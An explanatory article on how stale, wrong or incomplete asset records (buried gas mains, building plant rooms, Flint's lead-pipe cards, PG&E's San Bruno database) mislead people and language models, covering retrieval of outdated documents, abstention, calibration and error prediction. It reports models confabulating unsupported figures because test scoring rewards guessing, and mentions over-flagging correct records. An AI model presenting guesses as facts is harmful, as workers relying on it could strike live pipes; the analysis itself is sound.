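# Teaching language models to flag stale or incomplete records instead of inventing answers

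## Stale and incomplete records, and why a language model fills the gaps

Owners of buildings, pipes and cables keep records such as drawings, maps, database entries, maintenance manuals and minutes of site meetings. People who dig up, repair and extend these assets depend on the records, because much of what they need to find is behind a wall or under a road. Some of them now ask a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue a passage with likely words. The model answers from whatever records it has, and those records are sometimes wrong, out of date or incomplete. Getting a model to point this out instead of answering confidently is partly a machine learning problem and partly a much older record-keeping problem.

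Suppose a contractor in Britain plans a trench along a residential street, 2.5 metres out from the kerb, and asks a language model where the gas main lies relative to it. The model's only source is a utility map from 1987, which shows the main running parallel to the kerb, 1.5 metres from it, but gives no depth. The obvious answer is that the main runs one metre to the side of the trench and about 750 millimetres down, but both figures could be wrong. The distance comes from the 1987 map, and the depth is only the typical cover for a main under a carriageway, according to GTC's *Safe Working in the Vicinity of Utility Networks* (2025), a network company's safety guide. Nobody recorded the depth of this pipe.

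### Four faults in a record

A record can be wrong from the start. The draughtsman may have written 1.5 metres instead of 2.5, or copying may have changed the scale. *Avoiding danger from underground services* (2014), guidance on digging from the British safety regulator HSE, mentions scale changes as a particular risk with microfiche and digital maps. A map from last week can contain the same errors, so checking a record's age won't find them, and only independent evidence will.

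NTSB's *Enbridge Inc. Natural Gas–Fueled Building Explosion* (2025), a report by the US agency that investigates transport and pipeline accidents, describes a fatal explosion in Youngstown, Ohio, in May 2024. A worker clearing scrap from a basement sawed into an old gas pipe that his supervisor had told him was inactive. The explosion killed one person and put nine in hospital. The gas company's 2015 work order listed the pipe as disconnected from the main, with its valve closed. Investigators found the valve open and the pipe still connected. The company's procedure at the time did not require a crew to inspect the cut before someone closed the order.

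A stale record was once correct and no longer is. If the council has widened the road in the example by taking a metre off the footway, the kerb has moved back, the main now lies 2.5 metres from it, and the trench runs straight over the pipe, even though neither the pipe nor the map has changed. HSE lists moved kerb lines among the reasons why plans can be misleading, along with regrading of the surface (which alters the depth) and cables that someone has moved without telling the owner. The remedy is to find out what has happened on the site since the survey, which the date on the printout doesn't show. Cadent's *Working safely near our assets*, a gas network operator's instructions to contractors, asks for plans generated within the last 28 days. A fresh printout will include pipes added to the operator's records since the previous one, but it can still show a line that a surveyor measured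 from a kerb in 1987.

An incomplete record leaves out something the question depends on. The map in the example doesn't show depth, and it probably doesn't show service pipes either, the small branches from the main to each house. Cadent (2023) warns in a notice printed on a gas plan that service pipes and valves are not shown but should be expected. DNV, which distributes Cadent's plans, adds that they may omit anything installed in the last 90 days, so even the newest download may be out of date. The right response is to name the missing item and get it, rather than assume that nothing is buried where the map is blank. People make this mistake too. The Northeast Gas Association's *PSMS Lessons Learned* (2026) describes a crew that was retiring a main and took missing or inaccurate records as proof that a building had no gas service.

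Two records may also conflict. Suppose a drawing from water works in 2009 puts the gas main on the other side of the street. At least one of the two records is wrong. Conflict is the easiest of the four faults to detect because an assistant can see it from the documents alone. The assistant should then give both positions and any reason for preferring one. Agreement between records is much weaker evidence than it looks. In Youngstown, the work order listed the pipe as disconnected and the system maps did not show it, so the two did not conflict. The contractor who marked the gas lines on the pavement in January and again in May marked others nearby but not this one.

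### Where a model gets its information

A model can get a fact in two ways. One is from its training text, which stops at a knowledge cutoff, the date after which the developer collected nothing more. The reported cutoff for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, is December 2023, so its training text doesn't include later changes to a law or a product. The cutoff hardly matters for the gas main, because the position of one pipe in one street was probably never in the training text.

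The other way is to give the model documents when a user asks a question, usually by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system searches a document store for the passages that best match the question and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes an answer from the text in the prompt. Developers can update the store without retraining the model, and RAG is the standard remedy for a cutoff.

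The weak point is the search, which typically ranks passages by how closely their meaning matches the question. The 1987 map matches the contractor's question just as well after the road-widening as before it. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, treat this as a separate problem from false or malicious documents. A genuine document's content holds for a certain period, called its validity interval, and its text stays the same when that period ends. A model therefore needs what they call "selective trust", which means following a retrieved passage only while it still applies. In their tests, a single outdated document often led a model to change an answer it had given correctly without the document.

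Those tests covered medicine, law, software and platform policy, where a model may already have learned the current answer in training. The contractor's assistant is worse off because it has no knowledge of its own that would conflict with a stale map.

### Why guessing pays

Researchers mostly call a model's inventions hallucinations. Confabulation is a more exact word for the kind discussed here, a fluent answer that fills a gap with content no source supports, such as the depth of 750 millimetres. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the habit to two stages of a model's development. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. It learns spelling and grammar, whose patterns recur throughout the text. It cannot infer an arbitrary fact that the text never mentions, such as a stranger's birthday, because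 no pattern reveals it. But it does learn what such facts look like, so it answers a question about the birthday with a date. Later, developers tune the model and compare versions by their scores on standard tests. Most of those tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Models therefore guess, as students do in an exam that has no penalty for errors.

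The pretraining half of the argument rests on a proof. Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a classifier that sorts plausible statements into valid ones and errors, by checking whether the model gives a statement more than a threshold probability. They then show that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements and δ measures a form of miscalibration that pretraining tends to make small. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates to one right one, so the middle term is tiny. If nothing in the data separates the right date from the others, misclassification is high, and the model has to produce errors at a high rate even when its training text contains none. A corollary ties the rate to facts that appear exactly once: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text are one-offs, a freshly pretrained model should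 get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

In the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give town meeting notes as a likely place to find such one-off facts. Site records are much the same. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test that asks models about things that don't exist, cites several earlier studies in which models fabricated more about topics that were rarer in the training text.

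The evidence on grading is less direct. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer almost none. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher if only accuracy counts. Kalai and colleagues also tested a safeguard on four larger models, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but accuracy also fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer going by the usual accuracy leaderboard would have rejected the safeguard. Only one of ten popular tests that the researchers reviewed gave any credit for admitting ignorance.

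This evidence shows that test scores encourage guessing, but not how much of a finished model's guessing they cause. The guessing is also avoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program never hallucinates if it looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Developers can also change the scoring to penalize errors.

Retrieval helps with gaps only when the search finds the missing fact. If the search returns a map that doesn't show the main's depth, the model again has an incentive to guess, and 750 millimetres is a very good guess. It may well be right, and an assistant could properly offer it as the usual depth under a carriageway, but it would be wrong to present it as the depth of this particular main.

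The grading argument does not explain the other half of the assistant's answer, the one-metre clearance. The assistant repeated that figure accurately from its source, so a test that marks answers against the source would score it as correct. A model that never confabulated could still give the contractor this clearance, and the digger could hit the pipe.

### Abstention, flags and calibration

Abstention means declining to give an answer because the evidence does not support one. If the 1987 map stops two streets short of the trench, the assistant should reply that it has no record of a main there and cannot give a position. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of questions that a model should not answer outright, also counts caveats and partial answers as abstention. For physical records, these are worth separating from refusals, because a contractor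 can use a doubtful position but not a refusal.

A flag is a statement that a record may not match the asset, with the reason and the check that would settle it. It can accompany an answer. In the example, the two together might read, "The map puts the main 1.5 metres from the kerb, but the map dates from 1987 and the kerb may have moved since, so I would dig a trial hole by hand before bringing in a machine."

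Over-flagging is raising doubt about records that are correct. If a crew exposed the main last month and found it where the map has it, a warning about the map's age wastes a morning, and a crew that gets many such warnings will presumably stop reading them. Kirichenko and colleagues track the equivalent fault in their tests through precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were warranted. Gas plans already come close to flagging everything. In its notice, Cadent declines to guarantee the accuracy of anything on the sheet. That is a sensible legal position and a good reason to dig carefully everywhere, but it attaches the same doubt to every pipe, whereas a model's flag is useful only if it appears more often on the records that are wrong.

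An assistant is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that prove right. If it gives positions for a hundred mains at 80% confidence, site checks should confirm about eighty. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% forecast. Calibration alone is not enough. A forecaster who gives the yearly average every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Similarly, an assistant that put the same average doubt on every map wouldn't help users decide which maps to check.

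### The asset is out of sight

All of this would be fairly simple if the assistant could look at the pipe, but the pipe is underground and the assistant has only text or an image of a drawing. A stale map can be identical to a valid one, so the assistant can't tell them apart by reading more carefully.

Let D be the event that the asset differs from the record on the point in question, and let x be everything the assistant can find out about the record: its age, its scale, the survey method, later works in the street, and whether the supporting paperwork exists. The assistant's task is to estimate P(D | x), the probability of a difference given those features. Two maps with the same features get the same estimate, even if only one of them shows its main in the right place.

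The Youngstown record had at least one sign that it might be wrong. An employee had entered the 2015 work order by hand, and company representatives told investigators that such entries generally came with paper documentation, but they could find none. The missing paperwork makes the record more suspect, though it doesn't show that the pipe is live. Past checks of similar records can give a rough idea of how often they are wrong.

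The company's checks after the explosion show that the estimated chance of a line listed as abandoned still being active depends heavily on which group of lines is counted. The company dug up ten other service lines that its records listed as abandoned at around the same time, and two (20%) still held gas under pressure. It also checked 5,951 other pipelines on its abandoned list whose records had inconsistent or unconfirmed data, and 79 (1.3%) turned out to be active, according to the NTSB. With only ten excavations, the 20% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. An assistant asked about the next line on the list would have to decide which group it belongs to, and could still be wrong about that pipe until somebody digs it up.

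## How far construction records depart from what was built

The two Youngstown checks gave very different error rates for one company's list of abandoned pipes. Getting a better figure requires independently surveying all the assets in a set of records and counting the differences. Such surveys are expensive, and few people have published the results. Most of the evidence comes from case studies of single sites and a large collection of accident forms that contain little information about maps.

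### Buried pipes and cables

*Evaluating completeness and positional accuracy of traditional utility records* (Adebiyi, Anspach and Sturgill, 2025) compares two maps of buried utility lines along a highway reconstruction project in South Dakota. One map came from the records of One Call, the American notification service that people have to contact before they dig. These records reflect what utility owners know or believe about where their lines are. The other map came from subsurface utility engineering, in which a specialist crew traces buried lines with instruments and surveys their positions. The researchers overlaid the two maps, measured how much line each contained, and then measured the distance between a line's positions on the two maps.

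The survey map contained 160% more utility length than the One Call map. Where the researchers compared positions, 32% of the footage agreed to within 2 feet (0.6 metres), and about 21% differed by more than 20 feet (6 metres).

The contractor in the British street was counting on one metre between the trench and the gas main. The percentages come from American highway records, so they don't apply directly to British gas plans. But if the 1987 map were only as accurate as those records, a one-metre clearance would give little assurance, and an error of 6 metres could put the main on the other side of the road.

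The missing length matters at least as much. For every 100 metres of line on the One Call map, the survey found 260. Even if all 100 recorded metres were real, the map left out 160 of the 260, or 62%. Suppose a contractor thinks, before looking at any map, that there is an even chance of a line crossing the trench, and the map then turns out to be blank at that spot. If a line exists, the chance of a blank is about 0.62. If no line exists, it is close to 1. So

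P(line | blank) = (0.62 × 0.5) / (0.62 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.38

The blank on the map lowers the chance of a line from 50% to 38%, whereas a complete map would lower it to zero. An assistant that reports "no utilities here" because of the blank is inventing certainty that the map doesn't support. The calculation assumes that every metre of line is equally likely to be missing, which can't be quite right, since a trunk main is presumably mapped more often than the cable to a road sign.

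This is one project, and engineers may well commission such surveys where they already expect problems. The survey is also imperfect. *Evaluating Utility Data Reliability* (2024), a conference paper that makes the same kind of length comparison for a South Dakota case, used a Quality Level B survey, in which crews trace lines from the surface without digging them up. Any line the instruments missed would make the 160% an underestimate. Errors in the traced positions would make the records look worse than they are, though they could explain a 2-foot gap much more easily than a 20-foot one. An overlay of two maps can't show whether the original drawing was wrong or the site has changed since.

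### What accident forms show about maps

Damage statistics seem to offer an easier way to measure bad maps, but wrong records are not among the ten most common known causes of damage in the Common Ground Alliance's 2025 data. The Alliance is an association of utilities, excavators and others who want fewer strikes on buried lines. Its *DIRT Report* (short for Damage Information Reporting Tool) pools the forms that people often fill in after a digger hits a pipe. The 2025 data cover 221,717 strikes in the United States and Canada, according to Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Underground Utility Damage Worsened in 2025* (2026). The top ten causes account for 86% of the strikes, and the tenth, digging after the locate ticket had expired, accounts for 2.2%.

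Other counts are also low. Heavy Equipment Guide attributes 2.16% of 196,977 reports for 2024 to lines left unmarked because a record or map was wrong. The equivalent figure in the Washington Utilities and Transportation Commission's *2025 End of Year Analysis* (2026) is 52 of 2,706 reports, or 1.9%. The Railroad Commission of Texas' *Top 10 Root Causes* chart for 2021 gives 5%, but as a share of strikes in the ten most common categories.

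Taken at face value, these figures suggest that bad maps are a minor nuisance. There are two reasons not to take them that way.

Damage reports may undercount wrong maps and records, partly because of how people fill in the form. Before a dig, a technician called a locator marks the lines on the ground with paint or flags. An excavator who hits a pipe a metre from the paint knows that the mark was wrong but not why, and is likely to write "locator error". In the Common Ground Alliance's 2022 data, about two-thirds of the damages from faulty locating carry that label and 10% carry the label for wrong maps or records. The Alliance thinks the first label hides many more mapping errors. It also says that utilities and locators often choose a cause from information they gathered to settle who pays for the repair, not to find out what went wrong. In Washington, the companies that own the lines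 filed 86% of the reports. The cause was given as "not listed" in 426 reports there, many of which had an empty comment field or a comment describing a cause that was on the list.

In the 2025 figures, locator errors (lines not marked and lines marked in the wrong place) together account for 23.4% of strikes. Wrong maps could therefore be the underlying cause of anywhere from a couple of per cent to about a quarter of strikes, and the forms don't contain enough information to narrow that range.

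The second reason is that a bad map alone doesn't cause a strike. A map can be 6 metres out without causing one if the locator finds the real line with an instrument or the crew digs by hand until it reaches the pipe. Washington had 531,979 locate requests in 2025, so the 52 strikes come to about one for every 10,000 requests. That rate includes only the record errors that both the locator and the digger missed and that somebody then coded correctly. South Dakota, the state with the poor highway records, had 457 strikes on gas lines in 2024. *Excavation Damage* (Zanter, 2025) attributes only 16% of them to locating and 58% to how people dug. An assistant that answers from the map alone has no locator to correct it, so the South Dakota overlay is a better guide to the risk than the strike rate.

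Locators find out where many lines are. Common Ground Alliance's *2023 DIRT Report* (2024) recommends that utility owners give them satellite-positioning equipment and a procedure for correcting maps from the field, with a quality check before a correction becomes final. Minnesota has run a pilot. On highway projects, recording a position costs least while the trench is open. National Academies' *Strategies to Address Utility Issues During Highway Construction* (2024) sets out procedures for inspecting utilities at that stage, and its research team field-tested how accurately low-cost equipment records a position. A highway agency that adopted these procedures would have measured positions to put in its as-built drawings, which are meant to show what the builder actually constructed.

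### Buildings

Two Canadian case studies found that plant room records were no better, even though people can see most of the equipment there.

In *Case Study of BIM Handover to Support Building Operations*, Cavka, Staub-French and Pottinger (2013) compared the basement of a new research building at the University of British Columbia with its as-built drawings and the designers' digital model. Most of the plumbing pipework was missing from the drawings. The number and size of the expansion tanks were wrong, and so were the size and position of a large control cabinet. In the bicycle room, a pipe missing from the drawing ran through the space needed to service a heat pump, and staff struggled to reach the pump when it needed repair. These examples come from one basement, and the researchers give no error rate.

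They also interviewed the people who keep and use the records. The university's records office took in documents whenever a contractor sent them. Its administrator could find any document and say when it had arrived, but added, "What I can't tell you is that it is right." Some contractors sent a manufacturer's general literature, which covered equipment that nobody had installed. When staff replaced a machine with a different brand, the office filed the new information without removing the old, so a retrieval system searching for the machine's manual could return the old manual or the new one. Maintenance staff also described learning that equipment existed only when somebody complained that it had stopped working. When they ordered parts, they sometimes didn't know whether they needed 80 or 120.

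Kim, Poirier and Staub-French (2020), in *Information commissioning*, worked with a public body in Alberta that manages more than 1,900 buildings and other assets. They took the digital model that the builders had used for a new museum in Edmonton and tried to make it usable for maintenance, starting with one boiler room of 400 square metres. For each piece of equipment, such a model holds a three-dimensional shape and a list of attributes, such as manufacturer or flow rate. The model held 572 attribute values for the pumps, and 56 of them (about 10%) agreed with the documents that the contractor had handed over. An expansion tank had 32 attributes, of which five were empty and three were correct. The model contained only three of the 63 attributes that the documents listed for a heat exchanger.

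The 90% error rate applies only to these items, which the researchers picked to illustrate types of fault. They scored the values against the handover documents and don't say whether anyone checked each one against the pump's nameplate. If the documents were as unreliable as some of those in British Columbia, a few of the "wrong" values may have been right. The museum's model was fairly accurate about shapes and positions, even though it was very unreliable about what kind of pump was installed. An assistant that gave the whole model a single reliability score would therefore mislead users about either the positions or the pump types.

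The researchers deleted all the attribute data except the equipment's tag numbers, and remarked that no data would have been better. This applies even more to a language model, because it might detect that an empty field is missing a value, but a wrong flow rate in the right field looks the same as a correct one.

Preparing the information for the 60 pieces of equipment in the room took one researcher 147 hours, or about two and a half hours each:

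- 21 hours went on comparing the model with the documents.
- 87 hours went on getting the right values out of the documents. Finding and sorting the relevant files took 39 of these, and reconciling terms and units took the other 48.
- 26 hours went on entering the values.
- 13 hours went on reorganising the manuals and linking them to the model.

At that rate, 1,000 pieces of equipment would take 2,450 hours, more than a year of one person's work, not counting a survey of the plant. Anyone who wants a large set of verified examples for training a language model should expect to spend at least roughly that long, unless the documents are in much better condition. The museum's documents came to 46,741 pages, some handwritten or too blurred to read easily.

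At another of the owner's buildings, which Kim and colleagues call Facility A, the maintenance team had no as-built drawings more than a year after people moved in. Much of the content in its construction drawings was out of date. The team also had over 70 binders of paper manuals, which it had stopped using because finding anything meant going through them page by page. Staff recorded equipment changes on paper log sheets. The owner also ran four separate facility databases, and people typed most of the shared information into each by hand. The field for a building's location was named "Address" in one database, "Location" in another, "Address/Location" in a third and "Client Area" in the fourth.

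Neither study reports the share of a building's assets that would fail an on-site check, the figure a developer would most want. The closest evidence is the gas company's check of its own list after the Youngstown explosion, which determined only whether each pipe was live.

### San Bruno

On 9 September 2010, a 30-inch gas transmission pipeline burst under a residential neighbourhood in San Bruno, California. The explosion threw a 28-foot length of pipe out of the ground, and the fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), took 95 minutes to stop the gas. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter to the company's president, traces the rupture to 1956, when PG&E relocated part of the line and installed a badly welded section with a visible flaw in its seam. The flaw grew over the years and gave way when poorly planned electrical work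 at a terminal in Milpitas let the pressure rise.

The as-built drawings described the pipe as seamless, meaning it had no lengthwise weld. PG&E told investigators the same thing, relying on its geographic information system, the database it used as its main source on pipeline design. But the pipe had visibly split along a lengthwise weld. The ruptured segment consisted of five pieces, some only about 4 feet long, with several types of seam. The state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (2011), quotes the NTSB's finding that these short pieces may have been weaker than the pipe in the records. The records also named a manufacturer, but investigators could not confirm who had made some of the pieces.

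*Report and Testimony of Margaret Felts* (Felts, 2012), written for the regulator's staff in their case against PG&E, examines how such a pipe got into the ground. PG&E had a habit of digging up old pipe and reusing it elsewhere without tracking where it went. After the accident, the company searched its files but could not document where the failed piece had come from. Laboratory tests showed weld defects visible to the naked eye, but a contractor could wrap a salvaged pipe in a fresh coating and deliver it without anyone at the site seeing the steel. The drawing presumably recorded the pipe that the job called for.

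From 1978, PG&E's records listed the line's pressure limit as 390 pounds per square inch for the stretch that includes San Bruno and 400 for the stretch before it. In December 2003 somebody crossed out the 390 in a log, wrote 400, and cited pressure readings from October 1968. PG&E said that staff had misread the old pressure data in the 1970s and that the later entry corrected the mistake. Felts argues that the company had deliberately given the two stretches different limits and had lost the records of this by 2003. No surviving document explains either change, and PG&E did not keep the intermediate revisions of the drawing that listed the limits. As she points out, even if the company is right, its operating records contained a wrong number for 25 years. An assistant with only the latest revision would report 400 and have no reason to mention a dispute.

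Some values in PG&E's pipeline database were guesses from the start. The company ranked its pipes for inspection and replacement with a risk model that required an operating pressure for every segment. It lacked the pressure history to provide one, so it had to enter a number whether or not it had a basis for it. All the readings for 1999, for instance, were lost during a move to a new server, and the back-up tape had nothing on it. A person filling in that field was much like the models that Kalai and colleagues describe, which get no credit for "I don't know". Once entered, a guess looked the same as a measurement. A year after the explosion, the database still had "a large percentage of assumed, unknown or erroneous information" about the line, according to the NTSB, as quoted in IBEW 1245's *Feds question transmission safety* (2011).

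Felts's testimony contains a small example of the same problem. She writes that PG&E staff had found 13 leaks on the line between 1964 and 1988 and knew the cause of only one. An earlier version gave 728 leaks and two known causes. The revised document still shows the old figures in margin notes that record deleted text, so a retrieval system that split the document into passages could return either pair of figures.

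PG&E denied that its data errors had contributed to the accident. Recording the pipe as seamless did not weaken the weld, but it gave the company less reason to inspect for seam defects. The NTSB criticised the company for relying on a database that it did not require to be complete or accurate, for ignoring seam cracks it already knew about on the same line, and for choosing an inspection method that could not detect a defective seam. Deborah Hersman, the NTSB's chairman, said that decisions about inspections and operating pressures had rested on "facts that were just plain wrong".

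### Traceable, verifiable, and complete

In January 2011 the NTSB told PG&E to search for every drawing, specification, inspection report and test record for its transmission pipelines in populated areas. The records had to be "traceable, verifiable, and complete". Where PG&E could not find such records, it was to test the pipe with water under high pressure. The search covered more than 1,800 miles of pipeline.

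The federal pipeline regulator later defined the three words. A record is traceable if it has a clear link to original information about the pipe, such as the mill's certificate or the purchase order. It is verifiable if separate documents confirm it, and complete if a signature, date or similar mark shows that somebody finalised it. The San Bruno entry fails the first two tests. PG&E had no original document for the piece that burst. The drawings, the alignment sheets and the database all listed the pipe as seamless, but their agreement added nothing if somebody had filled in the database from the drawings.

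The standard works well against records that were wrong from the start and guesses recorded in a database as facts, but it helps less with stale records. Even if the surveyor's signed notebook and a second contractor's measurements supported the 1987 gas map, the map would still be misleading after the council moved the kerb. The water test avoids this problem because it shows whether the pipe can hold the pressure today and doesn't depend on what anyone wrote about it in 1956.

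### How the gap opens

Record drift is the growing difference between a record and the asset it describes. In the cases above, part of the difference already existed when the owner took over the asset, and the rest built up later. Different causes affect different attributes. Moving a kerb affects only the distances measured from it, while a typing error can change just the recorded pipe material. The table adds assumed values to the usual causes because PG&E's database had so many of them.

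| Cause | What happens | Attributes it affects most | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded changes during construction | The crew builds something other than the drawing shows, and nobody redraws it | Routes, sizes, number of items, space around equipment, type of pipe | Missing pipework and wrong tanks in the basement that Cavka and colleagues examined |
| Later alterations | Somebody replaces a machine, moves a line or rebuilds a road, and the old entry stays | Distance from a kerb, depth, make and model, whether a line is live | Old and new equipment documents side by side in the university's files |
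| Failed handover | The contractor delivers documents late, for the wrong equipment, or not at all | As-built positions, model numbers, maintenance instructions, whether an item exists | Facility A in the study by Kim and colleagues |
| Copying errors | People retype values or move them between databases | Numbers, units, names, dates, sometimes a whole year of history | PG&E's lost pressure readings for 1999 |
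| Assumed values | A required field needs a number, and somebody supplies one without evidence | Pressure history, material, strength | The inputs to PG&E's risk model that Felts describes |

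## Predicting which records are wrong

An owner can estimate which of several thousand records are wrong by physically checking some of the assets, finding out what the bad records have in common, and applying that pattern to the unchecked records. Researchers have mostly done this with statistical models rather than language models. A statistical model takes a row of facts about each asset and returns a probability. One of the best-documented cases is Flint, Michigan, which had to find thousands of lead water pipes without knowing which houses had them.

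### Flint's index cards

In April 2014 Flint began taking its water from the Flint River and failed to treat it properly. The corrosive water drew lead out of the service lines, the pipes that connect houses to the water main. Each line has a public portion, from the main to a valve near the property boundary, and a private portion, from the valve into the basement. The replacement programme classified lead and galvanized steel as hazardous and copper as safe.

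Flint's records were handwritten index cards from the water department's basement and a set of annotated maps. The information came from a 1984 survey, according to UM-Flint (2016), the university whose mapping centre digitised it. *Flint Water Crisis* (Abernethy, Farahi and colleagues, 2016) reports that of 55,893 parcels of land, 25,843 were labelled "Copper" and 13,090 "Unknown/Other". Another 4,161 were labelled "Copper/Lead", with no note of which metal was where, and 149 were labelled "Copper/?".

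State inspectors and volunteer plumbers then checked the private portion in more than 3,300 homes, which they could do from the basement. Of the 1,586 homes with a "Copper" record, 97% had copper there. The records looked much less accurate once crews exposed the public portion as well. The percentages below come from counts in *ActiveRemediation*, a later paper by the Flint team (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018).

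| City record | Homes checked | Copper throughout | Lead in the public portion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1,489 | 75% | 24% |
| Copper/Lead | 1,076 | 10% | 86% |
| Galvanized/Other | 2,094 | 5% | 92% |
| Lead | 84 | 29% | 65% |
| Unknown | 2,034 | 7% | 90% |

About a quarter of the "Copper" homes had lead under the street. Many of those records may have been incomplete rather than false, because the label could refer to the private portion alone. Some of the difference between 97% and 75% also arises because crews often dug where they expected lead. Among the homes they checked, an "Unknown" record was a stronger sign of lead than a "Lead" record.

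Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz write in *Getting the Lead Out* (2020) that many of the records were "wrong almost as often as they were right". The team kept these records and let the model learn how reliable each label was.

### From checked homes to the rest of the city

The model predicts what a pipe is made of from inputs that include the city's record, the age, value and location of the house, and the results of water tests and basement inspections. If the city's card reads "Copper" and the model predicts an 80% chance of lead, it is in effect predicting an 80% chance that the card is wrong or incomplete.

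XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees, first gives a probability for each portion of each line. A second model then adjusts these probabilities by area. The estimate relies heavily on local results in voting precincts where crews have checked many homes, and moves towards the city average where they have checked few. The age, value and location of a house were the most useful inputs. The city's records and the basement inspections were noisy but still helped.

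On 1,606 homes held back from training, the model was right 91.6% of the time. It caught 97% of the hazardous lines but labelled about 27% of the safe ones hazardous. (The paper swaps the names of these two error rates in one passage, but only this reading fits the overall accuracy.) Labelling every line hazardous would have been right about 77% of the time, because most homes in the data had hazardous lines. The researchers picked the test homes at random, so a test home could be next door to a training home with the same pipes. Webb and colleagues later kept whole neighbourhoods out of training to avoid this.

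### Choosing where to look next

Digging up a line cost about $5,000 if the crew replaced it and $2,500 if it was copper. Crews could check a line more cheaply with a hydrovac, a truck that loosens soil with a water jet and sucks it out. This left a small hole beside the valve through which a worker could see both portions of the line. The check cost as little as $250, but 20–25% of attempts failed because the truck couldn't get through pavement.

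If p is the probability that a line is hazardous, a hydrovac check before digging saves money on average when

250 < (1 − p) × 2,500, that is, when p < 0.9

The calculation doesn't include the failed holes. It also omits a second benefit, that each result can improve the predictions for other homes.

In active learning, the model's current estimates help decide what to check next. In the procedure that Abernethy and colleagues propose, the model estimates a probability for every unchecked home and selects a batch for hydrovac inspection. The results go into the training data, and the model updates its estimates. Crews then dig at the homes with the highest probabilities, those results also go into the training data, and the cycle repeats.

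Inspecting only the homes most likely to have hazardous pipes improves the model little, because its predictions for those homes are usually right already. Inspecting at random improves it more but uses many inspections on homes whose pipes are easy to predict. The team's rule also picks homes at random, but favors those whose status is uncertain. In a simulation on 6,506 homes with known pipes, it tended to select homes with a risk near 70%. Hydrovac crews would have found hazardous pipes at 91% of homes when inspecting the likeliest ones and at 63% when inspecting at random, but the team's rule saved more money than either method.

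In the same simulation, 98% of replacement visits found a line that needed replacing, compared with 81% in the real programme up to September 2017. The 98% is optimistic because crews had already chosen many of the 6,506 homes for their high risk, and because it covers only the first 4,500 replacement visits. The 81% is also an imperfect test of the model. The researchers could freely choose hydrovac sites early on, but politics and logistics had more influence on where crews replaced pipes.

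### A year without the model

In 2018 the engineering firm AECOM took over the programme and stopped using the predictions. The mayor wanted crews to work in every ward and at every house on selected blocks, partly because residents complained when crews did a neighbour's house and skipped theirs. The share of homes where crews found a hazardous line fell from 70% in 2017 to 15%, according to Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019). The 70% seems to count every home inspected, while the 81% counts only visits to replace a pipe. The city was already bound by a court settlement over the water crisis, and in February 2019 the parties agreed that the model would guide that year's digging, according to NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*. The rate rose to 64%, according to figures reposted by BlueConduit, which sells such predictions.

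The cost differences were large. Webb and colleagues put a replacement at $5,000 and a wasted dig at $3,000, which gives a cost per replaced line of

5,000 + 3,000 × (1/r − 1)

where r is the share of digs that find a hazardous line. At 15% this comes to $22,000, and at 64% to about $6,700. The model doesn't deserve credit for the whole difference, since the city had deliberately chosen to dig in areas with little lead. In the first eight months of 2018, crews found lead at 156 of 163 digs in the Fifth Ward and at 46 of 1,220 in the Second.

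Those apparently wasted digs were a good test of the model, because they covered places where it predicted little lead. Webb and colleagues list the five precincts with the most digs. The model's predictions implied that 1,565 digs there would find about 300 hazardous lines, but they found about 130, less than half as many. The model was still right that these precincts had less lead than others.

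### Verification bias

A likely reason is that the model's training data came largely from homes where people had expected lead. This is verification bias, the error that arises when the cases people have checked differ from those they haven't. By September 2017 crews had identified the pipes at 6,506 homes and replaced 4,419 lines, so at least 68% of those homes had a hazardous line. The programme ended in July 2026. Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026) reports that crews had excavated 31,930 addresses, replaced 11,600 lines and cut off and capped another 1,380, so they had replaced or capped lines at about 41% of the addresses they excavated.

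In December 2016 the researchers had come closer with a much smaller sample, estimating from 159 hydrovac inspections that 52% of lines in the city needed replacing, according to the City of Flint's *Number of Service Lines that Need Replacing in Flint Rises to 29,100* (2016). The comparison isn't exact, because the estimate covered all 55,000 parcels and the court settlement left out vacant homes, according to Inside Climate News' *Flint Completes Required Lead Pipe Replacements*. About a third of the city's homes were empty, and they may have had more lead than the rest. EGLE, the state's environment agency, also reports in *ICYMI* (2026) that about 500 more lead lines were found as the settlement work finished in 2025.

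A smaller example shows how the bias works. Suppose a gas company's map has 1,000 entries. 200 look doubtful because they are old or lack paperwork, and 40% of those are wrong. The other 800 look fine, and 5% of those are wrong. In total, 80 + 40 = 120 entries are wrong, or 12%. Crews check 80 of the doubtful entries and 20 of those that look fine, and find 32 + 1 = 33 errors. If the company concludes from this sample that 33% of the whole map is wrong, it overestimates the error rate by almost a factor of three.

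It can correct the figure by weighting each group by its real size:

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%

But the 5% comes from one error in 20 checks, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. Even if the 40% is exact, the overall rate could be anywhere from 8% to 28%. The correction also assumes that, within each group, crews didn't choose entries they had private reasons to doubt. If they had checked only the 200 doubtful entries, no weighting could have recovered the error rate for the rest. A model that flagged exactly those 200 would catch every known error but miss 40 of the 120 actual errors.

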